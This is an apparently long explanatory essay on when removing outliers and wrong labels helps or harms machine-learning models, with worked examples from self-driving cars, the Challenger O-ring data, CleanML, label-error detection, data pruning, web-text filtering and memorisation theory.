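A self-driving car has to predict where people will go as well as detect them. Treviranus (2017), in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, describes a friend, Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes himself backwards in his wheelchair with his feet. He travels faster than most pedestrians, looks over his shoulder and does not keep to a straight line. At intersections, strangers may grab his chair, turn it round and push him back onto the sidewalk. Treviranus, who directs a Canadian research centre for inclusive design, expects machines to understand him no better than these strangers do. People who prepare data often delete outliers as noise, and many disabled people's data contain extreme differences from the norm.

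The article reports no test of a driving model, but a story about one circulates. In the version told by DREDF, an American disability-rights organisation, a researcher showed a model images of a friend who moves backwards in her wheelchair. The model did not recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should continue through the intersection, where it would have hit her. 1cademy's *Disability as an AI Outlier*, a short entry in a collection of study notes, adds a sequel in which later models, trained to recognise people in wheelchairs, ran the friend over "with greater confidence".

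This is an anecdote, and DREDF presents it as one. The friend in it is a woman and Adam is a man, so it may not be about him. It gives no error rate and cannot show how a current car would behave.

The sequel is plausible all the same. Suppose a model has seen n wheelchair users, all of whom moved in the direction the chair was facing. Adding one to each count, as Scholz's method does, but now with two possible outcomes, gives

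P(next one moves backwards) = 1 / (n + 2)

The estimate falls from 10% after 8 examples to 0.1% after 998. More recordings of the usual kind increase the model's confidence in the usual answer. The direction of the chair is a confounding feature. Extra recordings would help if some showed people travelling backwards or sideways.

Adding a category called "wheelchair user" is therefore not enough, because a dataset could contain many wheelchair users and still include nobody who moves like Adam. In *Disability, Bias, and AI*, Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019) point out that disabled people vary, even when they nominally share a disability, and that AI systems may miss the differences.

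Waiting for statistics before taking such cases seriously would also be a mistake. *The tyranny of the average*, an opinion article in University Affairs, objects that the systems for certifying ethical AI treat harms to outliers as "merely anecdotal". When cases are rare, it is hard to gather more than anecdotes. If one pedestrian in 100,000 travelled backwards in a wheelchair, a test set the size of Li and colleagues' would contain 0.2 of them on average, and collecting 20 would take two million labelled pedestrians. Staging a test with a few volunteers would be much cheaper, but it would show only whether the car can fail, not how often.

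The design of the software can also leave out a group. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The Board concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone.

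The missing category was a design omission, and the investigation did not trace it to anyone deleting such pedestrians as outliers. In LaCroix's example, a system learns from its data to look for crosswalks and fails in a similar way, but the remedy is different. More recordings of people crossing away from crosswalks might have improved the investigated system's classification, but that system also needed a way to predict that a pedestrian would cross there.

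### Choosing which drivers to copy

Driving data also record what the human driver did. In some systems, the driver's braking and steering serve as the labels for the camera footage, so a model trained on a reckless driver's data learns to drive recklessly. Hagendorff (2020), in *Ethical behavior in humans and machines*, proposes excluding or downgrading the data of people likely to drive dangerously. He argues that using every available recording teaches the machine to behave like the average of the population, when it could learn from the people who are best at the task.

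His method would assess drivers partly by how they drive, such as how closely they follow other cars and how hard they accelerate. It would also use personal traits associated with risky driving in accident research, including youth, male sex, impulsiveness, low income and poor mental health. The preferred drivers would be experienced and calm, with quick reactions, and would "tend to be female".

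Removing dangerous manoeuvres is well justified, because a tailgating driver, for example, sets a bad example of how much distance to leave. Those recordings resemble label errors, even though the instruments measured the driver's actions correctly. Removing all of a risky driver's data is harder to justify, because most of it is ordinary driving. People also drive in different places and at different times, so excluding some drivers may leave those conditions underrepresented.

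Suppose a company has 1,000 hours of driving data. Risky drivers supplied 200 of those hours, including 60 at night, and everyone else supplied 800, including 80 at night. Excluding the risky drivers cuts night driving from 140 hours to 80, and from 14% of the data to 10%. The detectors in Li and colleagues' study also performed worst at night. The company could avoid much of this loss by assessing each manoeuvre separately instead of excluding whole drivers. It could also use all the footage to train the car's perception, and exclude the risky drivers' actions only from the examples used to teach it how to drive.

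Hagendorff argues that such a filter would skew the model only if the tracking misclassified drivers in an overwhelming number of cases. In the example above, however, the company classifies every driver correctly and still loses 43% of its night driving. He answers the charge of discrimination by saying that the filter is meant to favour some people's data over others', and that a bias is acceptable if it is critical to a legitimate task. Driving skill clearly meets that condition, but sex and income don't, because they only roughly indicate how someone drives and the car's own sensors can measure following distance directly. He concedes that the method depends on surveillance and violates privacy.

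The proposal includes no experiment, so it doesn't show how much safer the resulting car would be. Another drawback is that careful drivers seldom get into trouble, so a car that copies only them may see very few examples of how to get out of it.

### Selecting crashes and near misses

*Self-driving cars*, a University of Michigan Engineering news release, describes a method that trains on near misses as well as crashes, largely in simulation. The university led the work, which was published in *Nature Communications*. According to the release, self-driving cars already handle most routine driving well, so the method concentrates on the rare moments when they might fail. It puts less emphasis on uneventful driving, although the release does not specify how much of this driving stays in the training data.

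Henry Liu, who directs the university's Mcity test facility, says training on crashes alone can create a "seesaw problem" in which engineers train a car to handle one failure and later find another aspect of the same failure or a new one. Near misses add examples of the car successfully getting through a dangerous situation, and in simulated testing they occur about a thousand times as often as crashes.

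An invented example shows why the successes matter. Suppose the car braked in 90 of 100 crashes. Judging by the crashes alone, braking seems to go with disaster. Now add 100,000 near misses, in 99,000 of which the car also braked:

crashes when braking = 90 / (90 + 99,000) ≈ 0.09%

crashes when not braking = 10 / (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

Braking turns out to go with a crash rate about eleven times lower. Deleting the near misses would remove the comparison that reveals this.

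The release reports a 90% improvement in the vehicle's "safety performance" at Mcity, though one caption puts it at "up to 90%". It does not define safety performance. The figure could mean a 90% fall in crashes per mile, or one crash where there used to be ten, but it could also mean a 90% rise in some safety score, from which we couldn't work out the change in crashes. Until the measure is clear, the figure is better evidence that the method helped in these tests than of how many injuries it would prevent on public roads.

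Selecting for danger skews the data on purpose, and that can have side effects. If dangerous scenes make up one in 10,000 in real traffic but half of the training set, a model may learn to expect danger everywhere and brake for no reason. Engineers can correct for this by giving each kind of scene a weight:

weight = share in real traffic / share in the training set

Here a dangerous scene would get a weight of 0.0002 and a routine one about 2. The full correction restores the real frequencies, so rare dangers again count for little in the average, although the model has many more examples of them. A maker who wants the car to put extra emphasis on safety would apply only part of the correction.

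Unlike the outlier rules in the invented car example, near-miss selection tends to keep recordings of slow pedestrians, because someone still in the road after the car expected it to be clear is likely to cause a near miss. But in simulation, this works only if the simulator includes such people. If every simulated pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s and every wheelchair rolls forwards, the car will never have a near miss with someone like Adam, however many miles it drives.

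## When does removing outliers and wrong labels make a model more accurate?

Near misses are worth keeping because a few unusual examples can change what a model learns. A single wrong number can also change it, and fitting a line to five points shows by how much.

### How one point moves a line

Take the points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 50), where the first number in each pair is the input x and the second is the label y. Least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors, gives the slope

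Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = 100 / 10 = 10

where x̄ = 3 and ȳ = 12 are the means. The fitted line is y = 10x − 18, although four of the five points lie exactly on a line with slope 1.

Deleting the 50 restores the slope of 1, so the line predicts 5 at x = 5. That prediction is correct if the 50 was a typing error for 5, but wrong by 45 if the 50 was real. The five numbers alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

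The last point moves the line so much partly because it sits at the edge of the data. Its leverage measures how far the line rises at xᵢ when yᵢ rises by one:

hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

This is 0.6 at x = 5 and 0.2 at x = 3. Changing the last label from 5 to 50 therefore raises the line at x = 5 by 0.6 × 45 = 27, from 5 to 32. Adding 45 to the label at x = 3 instead would raise the whole line by 9 and leave the slope at 1.

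High leverage also helps an error to hide. A residual is the label minus the line's value, and at x = 5 the residual is 18. But the correct point (4, 4) has a residual of −18, so an analyst who deletes the worst-fitting point has to toss a coin. It is better to predict each point from a line fitted to the other four, which gives the error

residual / (1 − hᵢ)

That is 45 for the last point and −25.7 for (4, 4). When the line is fitted without a point, that point can't pull the line towards itself and so look less like an outlier.

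### Limiting a point's pull without deleting it

Least squares gives a point more pull the further it lies from the line. The Huber loss stops this growth beyond a chosen distance δ. For a residual r it is

½r² if |r| ≤ δ

δ(|r| − ½δ) if |r| > δ

With δ = 1, the five points give the line y = 1.5x − 1. The slope is much closer to 1 than to 10, and it would be the same if the typist had entered 5,000 instead of 50.

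The Huber loss doesn't cap leverage, however. Suppose the typist had mistyped the input instead, recording (5, 5) as (50, 5). Least squares and the Huber loss with δ = 1 would then both give a slope of about 0.055. The misplaced point is so far from the others that the line passes almost through it, leaving hardly any residual for the Huber loss to limit.

A trimmed loss copes with both mistakes. It adds up only the k smallest squared residuals:

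trimmed loss = r²₍₁₎ + r²₍₂₎ + … + r²₍ₖ₎

With k = 4, the line y = x has a trimmed loss of zero in both examples, so the fit ignores the bad point. Trimming is still a kind of deletion, but the fit and the choice of points to ignore depend on each other. Someone has to choose k, and if the data has no errors, the method ignores good points. Finding the best subset is slow in a large dataset, so programs usually fit a model, set aside the worst-fitting examples, and repeat.

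*Robust and sparse estimation methods for high dimensional linear and logistic regression* (2017) compares a trimmed method with its ordinary version at telling two meteorites apart, using 270 measurements of their particles with 1,540 variables per measurement. The trimmed method had a much lower loss. But the reported loss was also trimmed, so it measures how well the method fits typical particles and gives little information about the rest.

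Neither method can tell us whether the 50 was an error or a real value. The Huber line predicts 6.5 at x = 5 and the trimmed line predicts 5, so if the 50 was real, both are wrong by more than 43.

### Cutting by input and cutting by outcome

It also matters which part of an example decides whether it stays. If the decision depends only on the input, then at any input that remains

P(y | x, kept) = P(y | x)

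so the relation between input and label survives. If the decision depends on the label, this equation generally fails.

Suppose ten correct points have inputs x from 1 to 5, with two points at each x, one labelled x + 2 and the other x − 2. The fitted line has a slope of 1. Deleting every point with an input above 3 leaves six points, and the slope is still 1. Deleting every point with a label above 5 instead removes only (4, 6) and (5, 7), but the slope falls to 0.46 because the high labels at large inputs are gone while the low ones remain.

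Deleting points with large residuals can bias a model when the errors are lopsided. If nine in ten deliveries take one day and the tenth takes 11, the average is two days. An analyst who deletes the late deliveries because they fit badly will estimate an average of one day.

Removing points by their input value causes a different problem, because it narrows the range the data cover. If the 50 was real, deleting everything at x = 5 leaves four points that describe the relation correctly up to x = 4 but don't show what happens beyond it. If the relation is curved, narrowing the range will also change the straight line fitted to it.

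In the invented car example, deleting the stroller scenes cut data by input, while deleting the slow walkers cut data by outcome, because the makers wanted to forecast walking speed.

### The Challenger charts

The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986 after hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Flexible rings called O-rings sealed these joints. The shuttle launched at 31°F (about −1°C). The evening before, managers at NASA and at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had discussed whether the cold was dangerous.

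The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers had compared temperatures only for earlier flights with heat damage to the O-rings. Those seven flights, at joint temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, showed no obvious pattern. Including the flights without damage gives a very different result.

| Joint temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Share with damage |
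|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 | 15% |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been 35 in 10,626, or about 0.3%. The managers needed to know how many of the cold flights were damaged, but they looked only at the damaged flights and left out the 17 undamaged ones, all of which were warm.

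Statisticians have since fitted the full record with a logistic curve, which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1:

P(damage) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × temperature))

*Synthetic Priors* (2026) repeats the exercise with 23 earlier launches. With no prior assumption about the risk, the estimated probability of O-ring damage at 31°F is 98.8% (95% interval 89% to 100%). With a prior of about 80%, based on engineering assessments, it is 87.3% (62% to 99%). Both figures are for damage to a ring, not loss of the shuttle, and both are extrapolations, since the coldest earlier launch was 22°F warmer. Putting the undamaged flights back into the data restores the relation between temperature and damage, but the data still include no launches in freezing weather.

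Nobody seems to have deleted the 17 undamaged flights as outliers. Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) say Thiokol's engineers had asked for the temperatures of earlier launches but not received them. The engineers still advised against launching, and their managers overruled them. Roger Boisjoly was one of those engineers, so he had a personal stake in this account, which responds to the charge by Edward Tufte, a writer on statistical graphics, that the engineers failed to draw the right chart. But both sides agree that nobody can judge the effect of temperature without the undamaged flights.

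### Repairing outliers in real tables

Examples with invented points can show that removing data may help or harm a model, but not how often it does either. Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) tested this in *CleanML* on 14 real datasets with seven standard kinds of model. Four of the datasets had outliers, which the researchers flagged with the three rules described earlier (standard deviations, quartiles and isolation forests). They replaced each flagged value with a typical or predicted one rather than deleting rows.

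For each combination of dataset, rule, repair and model, they split the data at random into training and test sets 20 times. They checked whether the average change in performance was larger than chance would explain, correcting for the large number of tests. In half of the comparisons they cleaned the training data, and in the other half they cleaned the test data given to a model already trained on clean data.

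| Rule for flagging outliers | Better | No significant change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartiles and 1.5 × IQR | 59% | 38% | 3% |
| Isolation forest | 34% | 47% | 19% |
| Three standard deviations | 8% | 90% | 2% |
| All 560 tests | 31% | 61% | 8% |

The three-standard-deviation rule flagged far fewer values than the other rules, which probably explains why it rarely changed anything. The dataset mattered as much as the rule. Two datasets, one of brain-wave recordings and one of sensor readings, accounted for 142 of the 176 improvements, while a dataset of credit records accounted for almost half of the 45 losses. One possible reason is that instruments produce glitches, whereas an extreme income or debt is often real. The researchers could not confirm this because they did not know which flagged values were errors.

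On one split of the brain-wave data, repairing outliers raised a nearest-neighbour model's accuracy from 82.1% to 95.6%. This kind of model bases its predictions on the closest training examples, so it is sensitive to values that distort distances. But both versions were tested on data that had undergone the same repair. If that repair removed genuine extreme values, the gain on raw recordings could be smaller. Guha and colleagues found that automated outlier repair tended to lower accuracy on records about people.

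*CleanML* also tested deleting whole rows. When values were missing, filling them in gave a better model than deleting the incomplete rows in 49% of tests and a worse one in 24%. Deleting suspected duplicates improved the model in only 11% of tests and harmed it in 22%. Li, Rao and colleagues traced the harm to the software mistakenly deleting records that merely resembled each other.

### Finding and removing wrong labels

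Wrong labels often do less harm than one might expect. Suppose 90% of the cases at some input are truly "yes", and a careless annotator flips 20% of all labels at random. The recorded share of "yes" is then

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

Suppose 90% of a group of similar examples should be labelled "yes" and the rest "no". If an annotator flips fewer than half of the labels at random, "yes" is still the most common label, so a model with enough data still learns the right answer. Random flips do more damage when data are scarce or when a large network memorises them. Errors in one direction are worse. If the annotator changed 60% of the "yes" labels to "no" and made no other mistakes, only 36% of the examples would be labelled "yes", and more data would only make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

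Confident learning, a method from 2021, is a form of the label check described earlier, in which a model predicts examples it did not train on. It first works out how confident the model usually is about each label j:

tⱼ = average predicted probability of j among examples labelled j

An example counts as a probable j if its predicted probability of j is at least tⱼ. If several labels pass, the method uses the most probable one. It flags the example if j differs from the recorded label. Suppose the model gives photographs labelled "dog" an average 90% probability of being dogs, and those labelled "cat" an average 60% probability of being cats. These averages are the thresholds. The method then flags a "dog" photograph with a 65% probability of being a cat, but not a "cat" photograph with a 70% probability of being a dog, because 70% is below the threshold for dogs.

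*Data Pruning* (Freese and Theunissen, 2026) reports that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, who invented the method, found that deleting increasing numbers of the examples it flagged improved accuracy more than deleting examples at random.

The results in *CleanML* are less encouraging. Correcting labels with confident learning improved performance in 47% of tests, but most of those improvements came from correcting the test labels, which can change the score even if the model stays the same. Models trained on corrected labels did better than models trained on the original labels in 17 tests and worse in 20, with no significant difference in 54. Only one dataset, about clothing, had naturally occurring label errors. Li, Rao and colleagues created the errors in the others by flipping 5% of the labels in all classes or in one class. On the clothing data, automatic correction made performance worse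 in 9 of 14 tests, while correction by humans beat the best automatic method.

Deleting flagged examples lowers the share of wrong labels whenever errors are more common among the flagged examples than in the whole dataset, which is an easy condition to meet. If 33 of 1,000 examples have wrong labels and a detector flags 40, half of them correctly, deleting all 40 cuts the error rate from 3.3% to 1.4%. It also deletes 20 correct examples. These are often unusual pictures, as Northcutt's false alarms were, and the model would have had most to learn from them. Checking the 40 by hand would remove the same errors and keep the 20 correct examples.

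### Pruning by difficulty

Many pruning methods rank examples by how hard a model finds them. One common score compares the predicted probabilities p, early in training, with a list y that has a 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the others:

score = √Σ(pⱼ − yⱼ)²

Suppose a model gives three possible labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The score is 0.37 if the recorded label is the first and 1.16 if it is the third. Another common score counts how often the model classifies an example correctly and later gets it wrong.

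According to a theory that Sorscher and colleagues proposed in 2022, summarised by Freese and Theunissen, one should delete easy examples first when data is plentiful and hard ones when it is scarce. A thousand easy pictures of the digit 7 teach a model little more than a hundred do, so it is more useful to keep ambiguous ones. But a model trained only on ambiguous pictures may never learn what an ordinary 7 looks like. Sorscher's team also found that most pruning methods did poorly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

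Freese and Theunissen tested both scores on synthetic clusters of points, handwritten digits and small photographs. They deleted examples in stages, easiest first, and retrained the model after each stage. They distinguish three factors that determine the outcome.

Pruning works because training sets contain redundant examples. By scoring examples to decide which to delete, researchers could remove about 40% of the synthetic data points, 90% of the digits and 40% of the photographs with almost no loss of accuracy. But deleting the same proportions at random worked nearly as well. Using the scores improved accuracy over random deletion by about two percentage points on the photographs and less on the other datasets.

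Mislabelled examples can make pruning fail. When the researchers replaced 30% of the labels with random wrong ones, accuracy collapsed, because mislabelled examples get high scores and pruning removed the lowest-scoring examples first. Removing the highest-scoring, or hardest, examples first fixed this. Accuracy rose at the start, and on the digits and photographs one score did almost as well as a ranking made using the list of wrong labels.

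The value of an example also depends on which others remain. When the researchers kept only a tiny share of the data, training on the examples ranked least important produced a better model than training on those ranked most important, and training on a random selection produced a better model than either.

Removing the hardest examples first is probably safe only when wrong labels are common. Suppose one in ten correctly labelled examples is as hard as a wrongly labelled one. If 30% of labels are wrong, the hardest 370 of every thousand examples include 300 errors (81%). If 3.3% are wrong, the hardest 130 include only 33 errors (25%), and the other 97 are correctly labelled examples of unusual cases. Three in four deletions would then be mistakes, although how much these unusual cases help a model is a separate question. The wrong labels in the experiment were also random, which makes them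 easier to find than systematic ones.

Results on text are just as mixed. In *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning*, Du, Song and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,200 models to detect hate speech, answer common-sense questions and summarise dialogues. Methods that select hard examples did well when they kept more than about 30% of the data, but with less they did no better than guessing or always giving the most common answer. Methods applied outside the setting they were designed for often did worse than random selection. "Hard" also has no settled meaning, since two methods that aim to select hard examples agreed little more than chance would predict.

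### Filtering web text

Language models learn from text taken largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages full of adverts, menus and garbled fragments. FineWeb-Edu, a well-known filtered collection, was made by asking a language model to grade the educational value of sample pages, training a small classifier to imitate those grades, and keeping the pages it scored highly. The DataComp-LM project trained a classifier to recognise pages that resemble good explanations and answers. Its main dataset contains about 1% of the original archive, or 3.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

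Filters of this kind usually improve test scores when the amount of computing is fixed. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that versions of Google's Gemma 3 trained on 172 billion tokens of filtered text did significantly better on eight common tests than versions trained on a random sample of the same size. The new filter also beat the FineWeb-Edu method, but the two used different language models for grading, so it is unclear whether the new method or the different grading model helped. In *From Data to Device* (2026), simple rules based on text patterns and word lists already brought a considerable gain for a small German model.

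It is tempting to conclude that these filters find the best text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, argue that they mainly remove the worst. An ideal classifier that has learned to tell a high-quality collection from ordinary web text gives a page x the score

score(x) = P(x in high-quality text) / (P(x in high-quality text) + P(x in web text))

A page scores well if it is rare on the web, even if it is not typical of the high-quality collection. Suppose page A has probabilities of 0.002 in high-quality text and 0.001 in web text, and page B has 0.010 and 0.020. Page B is five times as typical of the high-quality text, but A scores 0.67 and B only 0.33.

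In their experiments, stricter filtering generally improved a model's answers to school science questions. Beyond some point, though, it often made the model worse at predicting the high-quality collection itself, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. Filtering with a mathematics collection as the standard also lowered the science scores when the filter was too strict, probably because the remaining text was too specialised. Stricter filters can also skew which writers and subjects remain, and an average test score doesn't measure this.

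Filtering in these experiments always left enough text to train on without repetition. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied what happens when text runs out. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of them, and trained models of different sizes for as long as it helped. With little computing, the unfiltered text produced the worst models. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually beat all five filtered versions, even though the models were tested on how well they predicted cleaner text.

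The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens. Training on 10 billion tokens means repeating that set about 700 times, compared with only 15 times for the unfiltered text. After so many repeats, the model learns little more from the filtered text, but it can still learn something new from the low-quality pages. Even documents with their words in random order eventually helped, presumably because the model could still learn which words occur together.

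Large models tolerate scrambled pages in their training data because they can usually recognise them. The scrambling is evident after a few words, so a model with enough capacity can learn to continue such a page differently from normal text. The exception was the first word of a document, where the model has nothing yet to recognise and the scrambled pages did not help. Mohri and colleagues connect this to the difference between unusual inputs and wrong outcomes. They expect a model to cope with strange pages but to learn the wrong capital of France from enough pages that name Copenhagen. In a small check on four subjects, they found at least ten times as many web pages supporting correct answers as contradicting them.

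Filters can still be useful today. The researchers estimate that training on the whole 240-trillion-token archive would produce a better model than training on one standard filtered version only at about 10³⁰ computing operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. They extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to an archive 24,000 times as large, so the estimate could easily be far off.

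### The conditions for a gain

A simple average shows how these results fit together. Suppose n measurements have a random spread σ, and m of them are also too high by an amount d. The expected squared error of their mean is

(m × d / n)² + σ² / n

where the first part comes from the faulty measurements and the second from chance. Take σ = 10, d = 20 and a fault rate of 1%. A filter deletes all the faulty measurements, but also deletes a tenth or so of the good ones at random.

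| Measurements | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (1 faulty, 10 good ones deleted) | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 (10 faulty, 100 good ones deleted) | 0.14 | 0.11 |

With 100 measurements, the deletion does slightly more harm than good, because most of the error comes from chance and every good measurement helps reduce it. With 1,000, it does more good than harm, because the larger sample reduces the error from chance but not the error from the faults. Deletion therefore helps most when the faults push the answer in one direction and plenty of good data remain. It helps little when the faults cancel out, as random label flips often do, or when the model can learn to treat the bad examples separately, as large language models do with junk pages.

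The calculation also assumes that the filter deletes good measurements at random. If it deleted the highest tenth of the good measurements instead, the mean would fall by almost 2. That shift alone gives a squared error of about 3.8, more than 25 times the error from keeping all 1,000 measurements.

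## Why is it hard to tell an error from a rare but genuine case?

The outlier rules and label checks described earlier flag rare cases as well as errors. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that when a kind of case appears only once, we often can't tell from the data whether it is genuine or an error. A learner then has to fit such examples to achieve the best possible accuracy, even though some are useless or wrong.

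### The long-tail argument

Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of many kinds of case. For example, the label "bird" covers many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few kinds are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail.

Suppose a dataset has n examples and some kind makes up one in n of all cases. Then

P(the kind never appears) = (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 37%

P(it appears exactly once) = n × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ 37%

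and it appears twice or more about 26% of the time. An example that is the only one of its kind is a singleton. If the model learns its label, it will probably be right about other members of the kind, which make up 1/n of all future cases. If it ignores the label, it has to guess.

Far rarer kinds also produce singletons, and learning those is nearly useless. Feldman uses a mixture like the following one, here with 1,000 examples.

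| How often each kind occurs | Number of kinds | Kinds seen exactly once | Future cases belonging to those kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | about 184 | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 500,000 | about 500 | 0.05% |

Only 184 of the 684 singletons are worth learning, and nothing in the dataset shows which ones. With two possible labels, a learner that ignores all 684 and guesses gets half of the 18.4% wrong, which lowers its accuracy by about 9 points. A learner that fits all 684 avoids this loss but stores 500 labels it will hardly ever need.

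The average cost of leaving one singleton unfitted is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared once:

τ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. In the table it is about 0.27/n. Feldman also works it out for a standard long tail, in which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons and each unfitted one costs about 0.47/n. If there are ten equally common labels, a learner that does not fit the singletons makes about 7 percentage points more errors than the best possible learner, which itself errs about 15% of the time.

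### What the argument assumes

Above all, the recorded labels must usually be right. When some are wrong, Feldman's cost shrinks to

τ × (P(recorded label is right) − P(likeliest other label is right))

With two labels and an error rate of 3.3%, the bracket is 0.93, so ignoring singletons reduces accuracy almost as much as before. But Feldman notes that in most standard datasets the errors fall mainly on atypical examples. If all of them fell on the 17% that are singletons, about 19% of the singletons would be wrong and the bracket would drop to 0.61. If 50% of the singletons were wrong, the bracket would be zero and a curator could delete them without losing accuracy. The decision to delete therefore depends on the error rate among the unusual examples, and the overall error rate is a poor guide to it.

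The argument also doesn't justify fitting errors among common kinds of examples. If one of a thousand ordinary cat photographs is labelled "dog", the other 999 show what the label should be, and fitting the mistake can only do harm.

Enough kinds must also have frequencies near 1/n. If every kind were either common or vanishingly rare, ignoring singletons would barely increase the error rate. Finally, the model must be unable to work out a rare kind's label from the other kinds. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with film reviews. Comparing the numbers of positive and negative phrases usually identifies a negative review, but some reviewers praise a film repeatedly before saying that it wasted its promise. In the paper's simplified model, a classifier with a single straight boundary gets these reviews wrong however much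 data it is trained on. If 10% of negative reviews are of this kind and half of all reviews are negative, its error rate can't fall much below 5%. A classifier that can assign these reviews a separate region brings the error rate close to zero. The difference between the two error rates shrinks as such reviews become rarer.

Rare examples can also be useful in combination. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to add up the values of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but some were characters from other alphabets, each of which appeared only once in training. Networks that processed each image separately and memorised the training data could add up new combinations containing two of these characters. They did much worse when a strong penalty on large parameters stopped them memorising. Errors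 can combine too. In the linear model the paper analyses, the upper limit on the error caused by noisy labels grows in proportion to the number of features in a test case that appeared only once in training.

### Measuring memorisation and influence

Feldman's definition of memorisation compares models trained with and without an example i:

mem(i) = P(correct on i | trained with i) − P(correct on i | trained without i)

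A score near 1 means that the model gets the example right only if it has trained on it. The influence of i on a test example j has the same form:

infl(i, j) = P(correct on j | trained with i) − P(correct on j | trained without i)

Computing these scores directly would mean retraining many times without each example, or millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) needed far fewer runs because they used the same 2,000 models to score every image in ImageNet. They trained each model on a random 70% of the images, so each image was in the training set of about 1,400 models and missing from about 600. If 95% of the 1,400 classify an image correctly but only 30% of the 600 do, its memorisation score is the difference, 0.65.

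About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing an equally large random set lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest for a third of the data, but it is in the direction the theory predicts. If the memorised images were mostly junk, one would expect removing them to reduce accuracy less than removing random images.

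Feldman and Zhang tested the theory more directly by using influence scores. They looked for pairs of a training and a test image with the same label, in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They found 1,641 pairs, involving 1,462 test images (2.9% of the test set). Of those test images, 1,298 appeared in only one pair, so the model's accuracy on each depended on a single similar training image.

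They then removed the training images in such pairs from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of this loss came from the 888 test images in those pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

Some of the pairs make the benefit look larger than it would be in practice. When the influence was above 0.4, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs, and a deployed model won't usually be given a near-copy of its training data. But more than 80% of the pairs were below that level, and most of those were similar pictures taken separately.

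A curator cannot use these scores alone to separate errors from rare but genuine cases. Among images with scores near 1, Feldman and Zhang found unusual pictures with correct labels as well as ambiguous and mislabelled ones. A high score means that the rest of the data does not support the label, which is true both of an error and of a correctly labelled image that is the only one of its kind.

### Memorisation in language models

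For language models, researchers use a version called counterfactual memorisation, which *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) sets out as

mem(x) = E[performance on x | x in the training subset] − E[performance on x | x not in it]

Measuring how a single text affects a model takes a lot of compute because it requires retraining the model without that text, as *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. *TRAP* (2026) shows that the estimate from a single pair of models is correct on average if each text has a 50% chance of being in the training set. But that estimate is noisy, so using it to decide whether to delete a particular text would be risky.

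The scores published so far are mostly low. In *The Model's Language Matters* (2025), which compared several languages, most texts scored close to zero, and over 95% of Spanish texts scored below 0.02. This fits the idea that most examples belong to common kinds, but it is a weak test of the theory. The score measures how a text affects the model's performance on that same text, while the main claim of the theory is that the text helps with other rare texts.

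*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) found higher memorisation scores in written-out reasoning for rare inputs than for ordinary ones in three of four tasks. On the rare inputs, wrong steps had higher scores than right ones. The study attributes this to the model often falling back on a familiar phrase that did not fit. That is over-reliance on common patterns, so the finding is not evidence against learning from rare examples and may even be a reason to keep more of them.

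In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) studied a simplified version of text prediction, in which a learner predicts the next symbol in a sequence. They proved that any sufficiently accurate learner must store almost everything about a large number of singletons, including details irrelevant to the task, because it can't determine from one example which details matter. The proof assumes that the kinds of example are independent of one another, which they acknowledge is a big simplification for language. Real sentences share grammar and vocabulary, so a model can infer much of a rare text from common ones.

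### Two remedies that read the same signal

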